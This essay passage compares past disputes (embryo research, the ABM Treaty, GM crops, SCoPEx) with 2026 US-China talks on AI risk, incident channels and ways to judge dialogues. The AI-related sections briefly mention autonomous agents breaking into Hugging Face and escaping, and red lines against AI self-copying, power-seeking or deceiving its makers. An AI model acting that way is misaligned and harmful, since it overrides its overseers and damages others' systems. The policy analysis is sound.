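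Later events suggest that interests played a role. In 1983 President Reagan proposed a national missile shield, arguing that it was better to save lives than to avenge them, and Soviet leaders defended the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. McNamara remarked in 1986 that Americans were now making Kosygin's old argument for missile defense. The Soviet Union also broke the treaty by building a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, as it admitted in 1989. In December 2001, when Russia was much weaker than the Soviet Union had been, the United States gave the required six months' notice and then withdrew, citing the threat of missile attacks by terrorists and other states. Although the treaty lasted 30 years, negotiators could have identified this weakness in advance by asking Rawls's question about what each party would do if it became dominant.

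### Genetically modified crops

In the late 1990s, the governments that argued about genetically modified crops often had the same studies but disagreed about what to do when the studies were incomplete. American regulators mostly asked whether a new crop differed from a conventional one in a way known to be harmful. If it did not, farmers could grow it. Many European governments treated the missing evidence as a reason to wait. Their voters had recently learned that beef could transmit a fatal brain disease, after British officials had assured them that it was safe.

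More than 130 governments tried to write a treaty on trade in genetically modified organisms. Talks in Cartagena, Colombia, collapsed in February 1999, when six exporting countries, including the United States, Canada and Argentina, opposed the European Union and a large group of developing countries. The Colombian environment minister, Juan Mayr, then changed the procedure so that each bloc spoke through a few representatives. They drew coloured balls from a bag to decide who went first, so that no bloc could claim the order favoured its rivals. The governments adopted the Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety in Montreal in January 2000.

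Under the protocol, an exporter needs the importing country's informed agreement before the first shipment of living modified organisms, such as seeds, intended for release into the environment. Lighter rules apply to grain for food, animal feed or processing. The exporting countries had insisted on this because most of their trade was in grain. A country may refuse an import even if scientists are uncertain about the harm, but it must base its decision on a scientifically sound risk assessment. The preamble states in one clause that the protocol does not change any rights under other treaties, and in the next that it is not subordinate to them, so each bloc could cite the clause it preferred.

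The wording left open what would count as a breach of trade law. In 2003 the United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) that the EU had stopped approving new products. Under the WTO's own standard of evidence, a government may restrict imports to protect health if it has a risk assessment, and may act provisionally if there is too little evidence to make one.

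In 2006 a WTO panel found that the EU had applied a general moratorium on approving genetically modified products between 1999 and 2003, causing undue delay. It also ruled against bans by six member states. The panel did not accept that there was too little evidence for an assessment, because the EU's own scientific committees had already assessed the products. It refused to apply the Cartagena Protocol because the protocol did not bind the countries that had complained. It did not decide whether genetically modified products are safe in general. Europe lost the case, but the WTO's standard and the protocol's each continued to apply in its own forum to the countries that had accepted it.

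European opposition to genetically modified crops continued. In 2015 the EU allowed its members to ban cultivation on grounds such as farm policy or land use, without having to claim that a crop was dangerous, and more than half of them did so for all or part of their territory. This was arguably more honest than the earlier bans, because some opponents had objected mainly to corporate control of seeds or to a kind of farming they disliked. A WTO panel that examines risk assessments can't resolve those objections. Europe also continued to import large amounts of genetically modified soya for animal feed, which limited exporters' losses and may help explain why nobody forced a final settlement.

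### A balloon over Sweden

Some scientists think spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere could cool the planet. Harvard researchers planned to study such particles in the Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment (SCoPEx) by releasing up to about two kilograms of calcium carbonate from a balloon 20 kilometres up. The first flight, planned for June 2021 near Kiruna in northern Sweden, would have tested the balloon and its equipment without releasing anything.

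The Saami Council represents organisations of the Saami, the Indigenous people of northern Scandinavia and north-western Russia. In February 2021 it joined three Swedish environmental groups in asking for the flight to be cancelled. They pointed out that nobody had consulted the Saami or the Swedish public. They also objected to the technology itself, which could weaken efforts to cut emissions and could cause catastrophic warming if someone used it and then abruptly stopped. The researchers could show that two kilograms of chalk dust was harmless, but the objectors worried about where the research would lead.

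Harvard had set up an independent advisory committee in 2019 to examine the project's risks and its engagement with the public. Its members were based in the United States, and none represented the Saami. In March 2021 the Swedish Space Corporation, which runs the launch site, cancelled the flight. The committee then recommended postponing any flight in Sweden until the researchers had consulted people there, and the researchers agreed. The balloon never flew, and Harvard announced in March 2024 that the project was over.

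The experiment was halted without an agreement between the two sides. The Saami Council had no legal veto, but it had leverage because the researchers needed a launch site and a university has to care about its reputation. Consulting people in Kiruna earlier would have answered the complaint about procedure, but it probably would not have changed the outcome. The council rejected the purpose of the research, which a smaller or safer experiment would still have served.

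The halt also applied only to Harvard. In 2022 an American start-up called Make Sunsets released balloons containing sulphur dioxide in Mexico without asking the government, which responded by announcing a ban on such experiments. Another company, Stardust, raised $60 million in 2025 to develop the technology commercially. The people most willing to submit to outside review had stopped, while less constrained ones continued. Bostrom and colleagues raised this problem of a cautious developer losing its say. An opponent of geoengineering can reply that stopping a respected university still made the technology less acceptable.

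### The cases side by side

| Dispute | What the parties did not share | Who took part | What they agreed | What held it in place | What broke or strained it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embryo research | A view of the embryo's moral status | A mixed committee, its witnesses, then Parliament | Research up to 14 days, by majority vote | Criminal law, licences, dated records and, until 2016, no ability to reach the limit | Longer-lived embryos and calls for a 28-day limit |
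| Missile defence | A moral view of defence, and political priorities | Two governments, with scientists meeting unofficially | Strict limits on defences, alongside limits on offensive missiles | Rough equality, satellites and a complaints commission | A Soviet violation, then American withdrawal in 2002 |
| Modified crops | A standard for acting on incomplete evidence | Governments in five blocs, later a WTO panel | Informed consent for seeds, lighter rules for grain | Ambiguous wording and continued trade in animal feed | The WTO case, and the absence of major exporters from the protocol |
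| SCoPEx | A view of what the experiment was for, and who had to consent | Harvard, its advisory committee, the launch company and outside objectors | No agreement, only a halt | Dependence on a launch site and on public trust | Companies that did not seek the same consent |

### How far they apply to AI

Anyone who picks four disputes after seeing how they ended can support almost any lesson. The embryo rule had an exact numerical limit, criminal penalties and records that inspectors could check, and for a long time nobody could break it. One case can't show which of these mattered most. A different selection might have included exact limits that governments ignored from the start, or vague texts that worked well.

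These cases can help refute general claims, but they do not show how often negotiations like these succeed. The past 36 years of embryo research count against the claim that people must agree on moral foundations before they can share a rule. The WTO case counts against the idea that a signed text shows the parties have settled their differences, and McNamara's lunch with Kosygin counts against the assumption that opponents who reject an argument have not understood it.

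*Linkpost The emergence of cooperation*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares Adler's experts to the effective altruism community and concludes from his work that groups of experts can greatly influence powerful institutions. But a defence secretary had hired Adler's experts, and the rival government was coming to want a treaty for its own reasons. An AI safety group with good arguments but neither advantage should expect to achieve much less.

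The most obvious difference between these disputes and AI is speed. The embryo rule became law eight years after the committee was created, and scientists took another 26 years to approach the limit. The ABM Treaty came almost five years after Glassboro. If Cotra's six-month estimate is roughly right, a limit on AI could become urgent before a committee had finished hearing witnesses, so negotiators would probably need interim terms like the early curb that Percival asked for.

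Another difference is that the most capable AI systems belong to companies, whereas the two governments that signed the ABM Treaty owned the weapons it limited. The governments now holding talks on AI, including the United States and China, would first have to bind firms that are not parties to an agreement. SCoPEx is a closer comparison because a university ran it, but Harvard depended on the Swedish Space Corporation's launch site. An AI developer with its own data centre can start a training run without asking anyone nearby for permission. If a government required them to, the developer's chip and electricity suppliers might still be able to stop it, as the Swedish Space Corporation stopped Harvard.

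Compliance is also harder to observe with AI. American satellites spotted the Krasnoyarsk radar years before it could have worked, and an inspector can check an embryo's age against a logbook. A satellite can find a large data centre, but it can't show whether the computers inside are training a new model or answering customers' questions, and two training runs of the same size can produce systems with very different abilities. Developers might accept a cap on computing power because, like the 14-day limit on embryo research, it is easy to measure. But better methods could then make a dangerous system possible below the cap. The Warnock committee's 14-day limit did not have this problem, because an embryo on day 14 is at about the same stage whoever grows it.

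## Talks between the United States and China on AI risk

In 2020 Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, and co-authors from Britain and China argued that mistrust between countries over AI comes more from misunderstandings, and less from fundamental differences in values, than people usually suppose. They also argued that governments can agree on practical matters while disagreeing about principles, and that only some uses of AI need common rules. Hospitals in two countries can weigh privacy against better diagnosis differently without harming each other, but two armies with automated weapons could escalate a conflict that neither wanted.

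ÓhÉigeartaigh and his co-authors cite Western misunderstanding of China's social credit system as one example. The system was a web of separate schemes, and financial institutions issued most of the scores, but people in the West often describe it as a single platform that rates every citizen. Chinese observers make similar mistakes, such as assuming that the whole West shares American views on privacy. The paper recommended more translation, exchanges of researchers and joint research agendas.

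The official talks since 2024 are a hard test of this thesis. Meeting face to face should have helped if the main obstacle was misunderstanding. If it was a difference in values, the two governments would want different things from AI even after they understood each other. Their interests may also conflict, or each may stand to gain from an agreement but fear that the other would cheat.

### From Geneva to Shenzhen

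Xi Jinping and Joe Biden discussed the dangers of AI at Woodside, California, in November 2023. According to the Los Angeles Times, Xi seemed serious about setting up an emergency channel. Delegations met in Geneva in May 2024, and American participants came away disappointed. They said the Chinese side treated runaway AI as an almost theoretical concern and quickly turned to American export controls, which limit sales of advanced chips to China. The Chinese government's statement called the exchange professional and constructive but objected to American restrictions, while American officials complained about China's misuse of AI.

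That November, in Peru, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Under the White House's wording, a computer could still analyse warnings and recommend a launch, provided that a person decided. This is narrower than keeping AI out of nuclear command and control, though people sometimes describe it that way. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, called the understanding "a breaking of the seal" and urged the incoming Trump administration to continue the talks, but he says it didn't seem particularly interested.

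Both governments became more interested in talks on AI risk in the spring of 2026, when Anthropic revealed Claude Mythos Preview, a model that many in government and industry saw as an unprecedented cyberweapon. Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that the two governments agreed at a summit in Beijing in May to start a new round of talks on AI safety.

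On 20 September, economic officials from both countries discussed a channel for AI concerns, according to eNCA's *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China as officials set stage* (2026). Xi and Trump met at the White House four days later. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026) reports that Xi said the two countries should "draw on each other's strengths, not guard against each other". The governments then announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. Trump was less welcoming in public, saying that the United States led by at least a year and that he was "not looking to open it up", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

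On 10 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two countries to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Six days later the Commerce Department tightened its chip controls, including on overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November.

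### What the leaders agreed in Shenzhen

The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), contains one sentence on AI. Xi said the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. The account does not mention guardrails or military AI.

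American officials made larger claims afterwards. On 20 November Trump told reporters that he and Xi had agreed "we're going to do some joint guardrails", which describes a plan to agree on something later. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that nobody had announced what the guardrails would look like, when the two sides would negotiate them, or how they would apply.

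Bessent went further the same day, describing an agreement that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, as reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. But no written statement from the talks included it, according to *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* from VOA, the US government's broadcaster. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how the agreement would work or how anyone would monitor it. Xi's sentence about human control is compatible with Bessent's account but doesn't confirm it.

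| Subject | American version | Chinese version |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue announced in September | "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "AI Dialogue" |
| Its next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Incident channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| Human control, Shenzhen | Humans take part in military decisions (Bessent) | AI always remains under human control (Xi) |
| New limits, Shenzhen | "Joint guardrails" to come (Trump) | More communication and coordination on safety risks |

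Even Bessent's version is ambiguous. He said at one point that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" and at another that "no major military operation" should start without a human. If an officer ordered an attack and a swarm of drones then chose the targets, that would satisfy the second statement and probably violate the first. An officer who has ten seconds to approve a machine's recommendation might satisfy both but have little control over the decision. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, warned VOA that commanders could come to rely on machine recommendations under wartime pressure. He noted that the Chinese military wants AI to help it decide faster than its opponents. American commanders have reason to want AI for the same purpose.

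It is unclear whether the exchange promised for November took place as a separate meeting or whether the presidents' conversation was meant to count as that exchange. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

### The dispute over words

Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" because he thinks "artificial" means fake, so his administration says "super intelligence" instead. The White House claimed in September that Xi had agreed to the new term. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the American and Chinese statements side by side, and the English version of the Chinese one uses "AI" throughout.

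The two texts are otherwise almost identical, so the difference in names probably does little harm. It could confuse people who use "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than any human, as the campaigners for a prohibition do. They might think an "SI incident" cannot happen yet, while the administration means an incident with any AI. Neither text defines the more important word, "incident".

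Translation can also cause misunderstandings. On 16 November, the same day as the new chip controls, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal *Qiushi* warned that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. jacquesthibs (2026) explains in *Trump on superintelligence* that the Chinese phrase for the event that might cause this can mean an "intelligence explosion" or, more loosely, an "intelligence burst". American safety researchers use "intelligence explosion" for AI that rapidly improves itself, but a Chinese official who read about a "burst" might expect only fast progress.

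A scholar at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a state think tank in Beijing, has proposed that the two countries agree on shared terms for risks and on levels of response, instead of fixed red lines. A red line forbids something outright, such as building an AI that can copy itself without permission. Both sides have to agree in advance where the danger begins, and whoever is close to the line has a reason to deny crossing it. Levels could work like hurricane categories, with stronger responses to more serious incidents. At the lowest level, for example, a government might investigate an incident at home. At the next, it would warn the other government, and at the highest, the two leaders would speak within hours.

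Severity levels for incidents should be easier to agree on than red lines, since neither government has to give anything up in advance. But if no level requires anyone to stop, both governments could follow the scheme and still build a system that neither can control. A government could also grade its own incidents too low. The proposal therefore seems a good basis for an incident channel, but it would not adequately replace limits on what developers may build. The top level could require a pause, which would add such a limit, but the governments would then have to negotiate the red line after all.

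### What an incident channel needs

If an AI agent built with an American model broke into the control system of a Chinese power company, Chinese officials would have to decide quickly whether the break-in was an accident or an attack. A warning from Washington would help only if they had some reason to believe it.

In this invented example, Chinese officials initially see a 30% chance that the break-in was deliberate. They think Washington would send a warning after 90% of accidents and, as a cover story, after 30% of deliberate attacks. By Bayes' rule, a warning lowers their estimate to 12.5%. If no warning arrives, it rises to 75%, so once a channel exists, not using it makes the break-in look deliberate.

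If Washington hears about only a third of accidents in time, it sends a warning after 30% of accidents, the same rate as after attacks, so Chinese officials can't use a warning to judge which has happened. The channel therefore depends on what companies tell their own governments. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both countries would first need domestic systems that require major AI companies to report serious incidents. California's law gives developers 15 days to report most of them, which would be much too slow. Chinese rules require operators of critical systems to report serious cybersecurity incidents within an hour, but a developer whose model behaves strangely inside a laboratory might not think the rules apply.

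The two governments also have to agree on which incidents require a warning. Triolo expects one trigger to be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. If the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July had entered a similar Chinese site instead, Triolo's threshold would have required a warning, while Chan's might not have. A low threshold gives earlier notice but could overwhelm the staff with minor reports. It also requires each side to reveal more about its own failures.

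Someone with technical knowledge has to receive the warning and be able to reach a decision-maker. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, thinks both leaders should be told quickly about an incident that affected nuclear command systems. As of 17 November, public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

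Even a well-staffed channel can fail if one side won't use it. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. His ministry said the United States had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation. American officials think a hotline is for times when relations are bad, but their Chinese counterparts seemed to see taking the call as a concession. It would help if the two sides agreed in advance that answering an AI alert implies nothing about who was to blame.

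Finally, an alert can reveal secrets. To explain how an agent escaped, a company might have to describe a weakness that the other country's hackers could exploit, or a capability that its rivals didn't know it had. Triolo thinks how long the channel lasts will depend on how well it protects sensitive information. A first message could state only which systems are affected, whether the agent is still active and how to block it.

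### What unofficial talks have produced

Experts and former officials can discuss such details before their governments are ready to. Unofficial talks between people from rival states are called Track II dialogues, and the Pugwash meetings on missile defence were an early example.

The International Dialogues on AI Safety have brought together leading Chinese and Western scientists since October 2023. In Beijing in March 2024, participants including Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao agreed on red lines for AI. They said that no AI should copy or improve itself without human approval, seek power, help people build weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks on its own, or deceive its makers. In Venice that September, the group called for international arrangements to prepare for AI emergencies. In Shanghai in July 2025, it asked for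 red lines that outsiders could verify.

Another group, organised by Brookings and Tsinghua University, has discussed AI and national security since 2019. It has worked on a joint glossary of AI terms, the kind of work both ÓhÉigeartaigh and the Beijing scholar recommend.

At these meetings, Chinese and American scientists have agreed on what would be dangerous, sometimes in more detail than their governments have. This is evidence against the idea that the two cultures see AI risk in incompatible ways, although the organisers choose participants who already take the risk seriously.

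It is much harder to show that the meetings influenced officials. The participants had access to them. Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, and Xue Lan, who has chaired a government committee of experts on AI governance, both signed the Beijing statement. The timing also fits, since the governments agreed on an incident channel two years after the Venice meeting asked for emergency arrangements. But Xi already favoured a channel at Woodside, only weeks after the scientists' first meeting, and officials credit Mythos with reviving the idea. No government has adopted the scientists' red lines. Demonstrating influence would require drafts, memoranda or testimony showing that an official changed a position because of a Track II proposal. Without such evidence, it is reasonable to say that the meetings prepared ideas that officials could use later, but not that they caused the agreement.

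### Culture, interest and distrust

Culture explains the least about how the two governments differ on AI risk. Both say that people must stay in control of AI, and both became more interested in talks within weeks of Mythos appearing, much faster than a culture changes. In Geneva, the Chinese delegation's doubts about runaway AI resembled those of Kapoor and Narayanan, who live in the United States. Scott Kennedy, who studies the Chinese economy at a Washington think tank, says that Beijing sees several races and concentrates on using AI in factories and services. That focus reflects a forecast about where AI's value lies, which can change.

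There are signs that this is changing. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, calls the *Qiushi* warning the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. He adds that some readers may take the article as the journal's own view and not a change in policy, and that it does not call for slowing down. According to jacquesthibs, the Chinese company Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training".

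Misunderstanding accounts for some of the difficulty in the talks. Sheehan says many Americans in the field can't believe China isn't focused on artificial general intelligence, and wonder whether it has a secret programme "hidden in the mountains somewhere". He and most other insiders quoted by the Los Angeles Times think Beijing's instructions to Chinese companies show its real priorities. Company valuations are consistent with this view. The newspaper reported in May that OpenAI was worth nearly $800 billion, while leading Chinese AI companies on the stock market were worth about $20 billion. Daniel Remler, who took part in the Geneva talks for the State Department, is not convinced. He thinks China is behind because it lacks chips, and points out that the heads of its top laboratories say so openly.

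China may be behind both by choice and for lack of chips, since a country short of chips has good reason to prefer applications that need fewer of them. The reason matters for bargaining. China would give up little by accepting a limit on frontier training if it is behind by choice, but it may see the same limit as an attempt to make its position permanent if it is behind for lack of chips.

Each side's interests better explain what it asks for. The United States is ahead in AI, so Trump wants to keep its companies' knowledge secret, while Xi asks for openness and chips because China is behind. To the Chinese government, which mainly wants AI in its factories, the export controls it raised in Geneva were relevant because they were already doing harm, while runaway AI was not. American officials see the controls as a security measure. Bessent calls the American lead the best defence against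 "dangerous" Chinese models that people are using in cyberattacks. Mythos gave the two governments a new common interest, because a system that can break into banks and hospitals threatens both countries, whoever builds it.

Distrust helps explain why the United States and China have promised so little even where their interests overlap. Sullivan says that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap". They have some reason to, since the new chip controls came three days before the Shenzhen meeting. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), an article in the Communist Party-owned newspaper Global Times, reports that China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected to the controls. Former American officials have also defended the AI talks as a way to learn about China's advances and vulnerabilities, which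 could make a Chinese negotiator hesitate to describe an accident.

American officials distrust China partly because they now believe that the terms of its entry into the World Trade Organization, and a cybersecurity agreement with the Obama administration, put American companies at a disadvantage. Some fear that China will again say it is behind in order to win concessions. In April 2026 the White House accused Chinese actors of copying American models on an "industrial scale", though it did not accuse Beijing of endorsing this. Better translation would correct some false beliefs on both sides, but it would not remove these suspicions, because they rest partly on what the other side has done.

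Each side also doubts that relations will stay this warm. In The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, Zhu Feng of Nanjing University says that summits will not change America's basic choice to compete. Minval Politika's *Foreign Affairs*, a Russian summary of an essay in the American magazine of that name, describes an unspoken consensus in Beijing that hostility will return after Trump leaves office, if not before. Chris McGuire, a former American official, thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most the relationship can bear.

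Self-interest is hard to distinguish from distrust, because a government that would lose from a deal can always say it doesn't trust the other side. Relaxing US chip controls would be a partial test. If China then accepted a clear reporting threshold, the controls would probably have been the obstacle. If it still refused, distrust or a wish to hide its failures would be a more likely explanation.

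ÓhÉigeartaigh and his co-authors were right that differences in values are a smaller obstacle than people often suppose, though national interests seem to matter more than misunderstanding. Their second claim, that countries can agree on practice before principle, also has some support, since the two governments set up an incident channel without sharing a view of how likely AI is to escape control. On human control, however, they accepted the principle easily but have not yet said in public what an officer, a company or a laboratory would have to do differently.

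The understandings so far have not required either government to stop anything it was planning to do. The United States, for example, had already promised in 2022 to keep a human involved in any decision to use nuclear weapons. George Chen, a consultant who was in Shenzhen for the summit, argues in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the two sides may want to build trust by starting with easier subjects, such as farm trade. An easy start on AI would be for officials to review the known incidents of 2026 together and say which ones each government would have reported, to whom, and how soon.

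## Judging whether a dialogue works and when to leave it

Participants often call a dialogue a success because the mood improved or because everyone signed something, even if no company or government then did anything differently. It is better to separate five possible results and measure each against what would have happened anyway:

| Result | What to measure | What to compare it with |
|---|---|---|
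| Accurate understanding | Whether each side accepts the other's statement of its case | The same test with people who only read each other's work |
| Less hostility | How warmly people rate the other side, immediately and three months later | People who talked to an opponent without knowing it |
| Changed beliefs | Private forecasts before and after | Forecasts over the same weeks by people who did not take part |
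| An agreed text | Acts that both sides separately call a breach | What each side had already promised |
| Changed conduct | Models delayed, inspectors admitted, money spent | The party's own earlier plans, and similar organisations outside the talks |

The forecasters of 2023 mostly understood each other but hardly changed their estimates. The two camps that wrote a joint text in 2025 agreed on six policies, but no company had to follow them. A party can also change its conduct without first changing its beliefs, as when a developer admits inspectors in exchange for something it wants.

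### Why one result does not lead to the next

The best evidence on hostility comes from experiments with American voters. In *The promise and pitfalls of cross-partisan conversations for reducing affective polarization*, Santoro and Broockman (2022) paired 478 people with supporters of the other party for video calls of about 12 minutes. Everyone discussed their idea of a perfect day, but only some knew their partner supported the other party. Those who knew rated that party's voters 9 degrees warmer on a 100-degree scale than those who didn't. Three months later the difference had vanished. Even right after the call, both groups were equally willing to vote for candidates of their own party who violated democratic norms. In a second experiment, pairs who discussed why each supported their own party did not become measurably warmer. People in a dialogue about AI have to discuss their disagreement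 eventually, so a convener shouldn't rely on goodwill from a shared dinner.

Voelkel, Stagnaro, Chu and colleagues (2024), in *Megastudy testing 25 treatments to reduce antidemocratic attitudes and partisan animosity*, tested short online treatments on 32,059 Americans. Of the 25 treatments, 23 reduced hostility towards the other party, by up to 10.5 points out of 100. Only six reduced support for undemocratic practices and five reduced support for political violence, and these were generally not the treatments that reduced hostility most. But treatments that reduced hostility also tended to make people less willing to support undemocratic candidates, so *The evolving study of political polarization*, a review of this research, seems slightly too pessimistic when it says that warmer feelings rarely change political behaviour. The review also reports that some critics think treating a quarrel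 as mere hostility can hide a real dispute about power. For example, an illustrator who has lost commissions to AI might leave a workshop liking the developers more and still want them to pay her.

Understanding opponents better doesn't reliably reduce hostility either. *Correcting misperceptions of partisan opponents is not effective at treating democratic ills* (Dias, Aarslew and colleagues, 2024) found that correcting Americans' false beliefs about the other party had no consistent effect on hostility or support for violence. It also found that people's perceptions of their opponents fluctuate so much that a month of ordinary life would probably overwhelm most corrections. *Correcting misperceptions of the other political party does not robustly reduce support* (Druckman, 2023) found that corrections had no effect when people also received competing information. Voelkel and colleagues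 found that corrections did reduce support for violence, but their participants had only just read them. An advocate who leaves a workshop may hear competing information from colleagues the same afternoon.

Longer contact may have more lasting effects. *Long-Term Effects of Peace Workshops in Protracted Conflicts* (Malhotra and Liyanage, 2005) compared participants in a four-day workshop in Sri Lanka with two other groups. A year later, participants still felt more empathy for the other ethnic group and gave more money to help its poor children, which is a small change in conduct. A separate randomized study in Sri Lanka by USIP, a peace institute funded by the US Congress, concluded that reconciliation work may do little in the short term to prevent mass atrocities.

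It is especially hard to judge whether a dialogue about AI changed conduct because there are so few leading developers. Suppose four of the five companies in a forum start reporting incidents within a year, and so do three of five companies outside it. The forum may have changed the conduct of about one company, and that company may have joined because it already planned to report. A convener could ask each party for a sealed statement of its plans before the talks and open the statements a year later. Companies might understate their plans to look generous afterwards, so the convener should also check budgets and internal schedules from when the statements were written.

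### When to believe a costless statement

Economists call a statement "cheap talk" if the speaker loses nothing by making it, it binds nobody and it can't be checked. In 1982 Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed that cheap talk can still be informative, but becomes less informative as the speaker's and listener's interests diverge.

Suppose a developer knows how many days of testing its new model needs, and a regulator knows only that every number from 0 to 100 is equally likely. The regulator wants to order exactly the right number, and the developer always wants ten days fewer. If the regulator believed exact numbers, the developer would give one that was ten too low. But the regulator can believe a rough statement. If it orders 35 days when the developer says "short" and 85 when it says "long", the developer will say "short" when the model needs fewer than 70 days and "long" when it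 needs more. At exactly 70, the developer would like 60 days, which is halfway between the two orders. The orders are also the regulator's best estimates, because 35 is the average of 0 and 70, and 85 is the average of 70 and 100. If the developer wanted at least 25 days fewer, nothing it said would help the regulator.

A convener can learn more by asking rough questions, such as whether a new model is more dangerous than the last, than by demanding a precise figure that nobody can verify.

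Promises need a different test. In a 1996 survey of the theory, Joseph Farrell and Matthew Rabin asked whether the speaker would want to keep the promise if the listener believed it, and whether the speaker would want the listener to believe it only if it were true. A developer that says "we will pause if you do" may fail the second part. If it would gain from a rival's pause even while continuing its own training, it has a reason to make the promise whether or not it intends to keep it.

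For the same reason, Sam Altman's remark after the Hugging Face break-in that "we may have to pace" AI development is weak evidence of what OpenAI will do. He also said, according to Axios, that the breach had forced the company to pause its model training. That is better evidence because a pause sets the company back, though outsiders would need the training records to know by how much.

A demanding early step helps only if a party acting in bad faith would refuse to take it. Suppose a sincere company values the talks at 10 and a company that only wants delay values them at 6. Both would accept a step with a burden of 3, but only the sincere company would accept a burden of 8. However, a company about to release a profitable model may value delay at 12, and it would then accept the burden of 8 too. A promise not to release the model during the talks would work better, because it removes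 the benefit of delay.

### Signs of bad faith

A party may use talks to gain legitimacy as well as to delay a decision. In July 2020 a coalition of advocacy groups wrote to five members of Facebook's new Oversight Board, which was meant to review the company's content decisions (Accountable Tech, 2020). The groups urged the members to demand real authority immediately or publicly step down, since the board would not start work until late autumn. A participant in talks about AI can similarly ask what decisions the group can affect, and whether a company taking part would still attend if it could not publicise the meeting.

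Parties can also use talks to collect information. A developer might learn which of its weaknesses campaigners know about, then fix only those. Dialogues are meant to exchange some information, so the warning sign is a party that asks many questions and answers few. To guard against this, the two sides can take turns releasing documents, one set at a time.

A company can divide its opponents by offering one group something in private. For example, it might offer to fund a safety group's research if the group stops supporting a union's demand for audits. The groups can protect themselves by agreeing beforehand to tell each other about such offers.

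A party's willingness to accept an outside observer is another sign of good faith, especially if the observer can see records as well as attend meetings. None of these signs is conclusive. A company may refuse an observer because it fears leaks, or move slowly because its lawyers disagree. A party can also dominate talks without acting in bad faith. Agence Europe's *Two NGOs denounce intensive lobbying by digital giants* reports two campaign groups' claim that large technology companies had "structural advantages" in negotiations over the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. If the companies did have such advantages, the remedy would be to change who takes part and how they draft the text, whatever the companies' motives.

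### The case for refusing to talk

Some critics of AI companies refuse to join forums on existential risk because they think the choice of subject favours the companies. In 2023, *Nature*'s editors urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday", as *Big bang, low bar* recounts. An article in The Wire Science argues that drawing attention to a hypothetical threat requires far less sacrifice from AI's builders than dealing with the harm they already cause. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* adds that wealthy parties' focus on existential risk encourages investment at the expense of people in poorer countries. Someone who holds these views would see attending such a forum as endorsing its agenda, even if she objected to it at every meeting.

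*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments that tested part of this argument with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some people read five headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, others read about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read none. The headlines about catastrophe made people think AI more capable of causing one, but did not consistently reduce their concern about harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses. People in every group thought these harms more likely than a catastrophe.

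One result pointed towards distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read the catastrophic headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference just missed statistical significance after correcting for the number of tests. The third and largest experiment found no such drop.

Headlines about extinction therefore don't seem to make the public care much less about present harms. But the experiments tested only brief exposure, and critics also worry about legislators, funders and regulators. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the findings don't settle what longer exposure does or how those groups respond. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) doubts another of the critics' claims, that talk of extinction caused the boom in AI investment. It suggests that ChatGPT caused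 the boom, and that the boom then made people more worried about extinction.

A more practical objection remains unanswered. If a civil rights group has four policy staff and sends one of them to a forum full time, it gives up a quarter of its policy capacity. The group has to compare what that person could achieve in the forum with what they could achieve elsewhere.

Access Now, a digital rights organisation, resigned in October 2020 after a year in the Partnership on AI, which brings companies and civil society together. It said that it had learned from the conversations but had not found that the Partnership changed its member companies' attitudes. More governments were also becoming willing to ban facial recognition, so Access Now thought it could achieve more outside. The Partnership's director, Terah Lyons, told VentureBeat that the Partnership worked closely with technology companies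 to change their behaviour. That may be true, but a dissatisfied member has little reason to stay if nobody can observe that influence.

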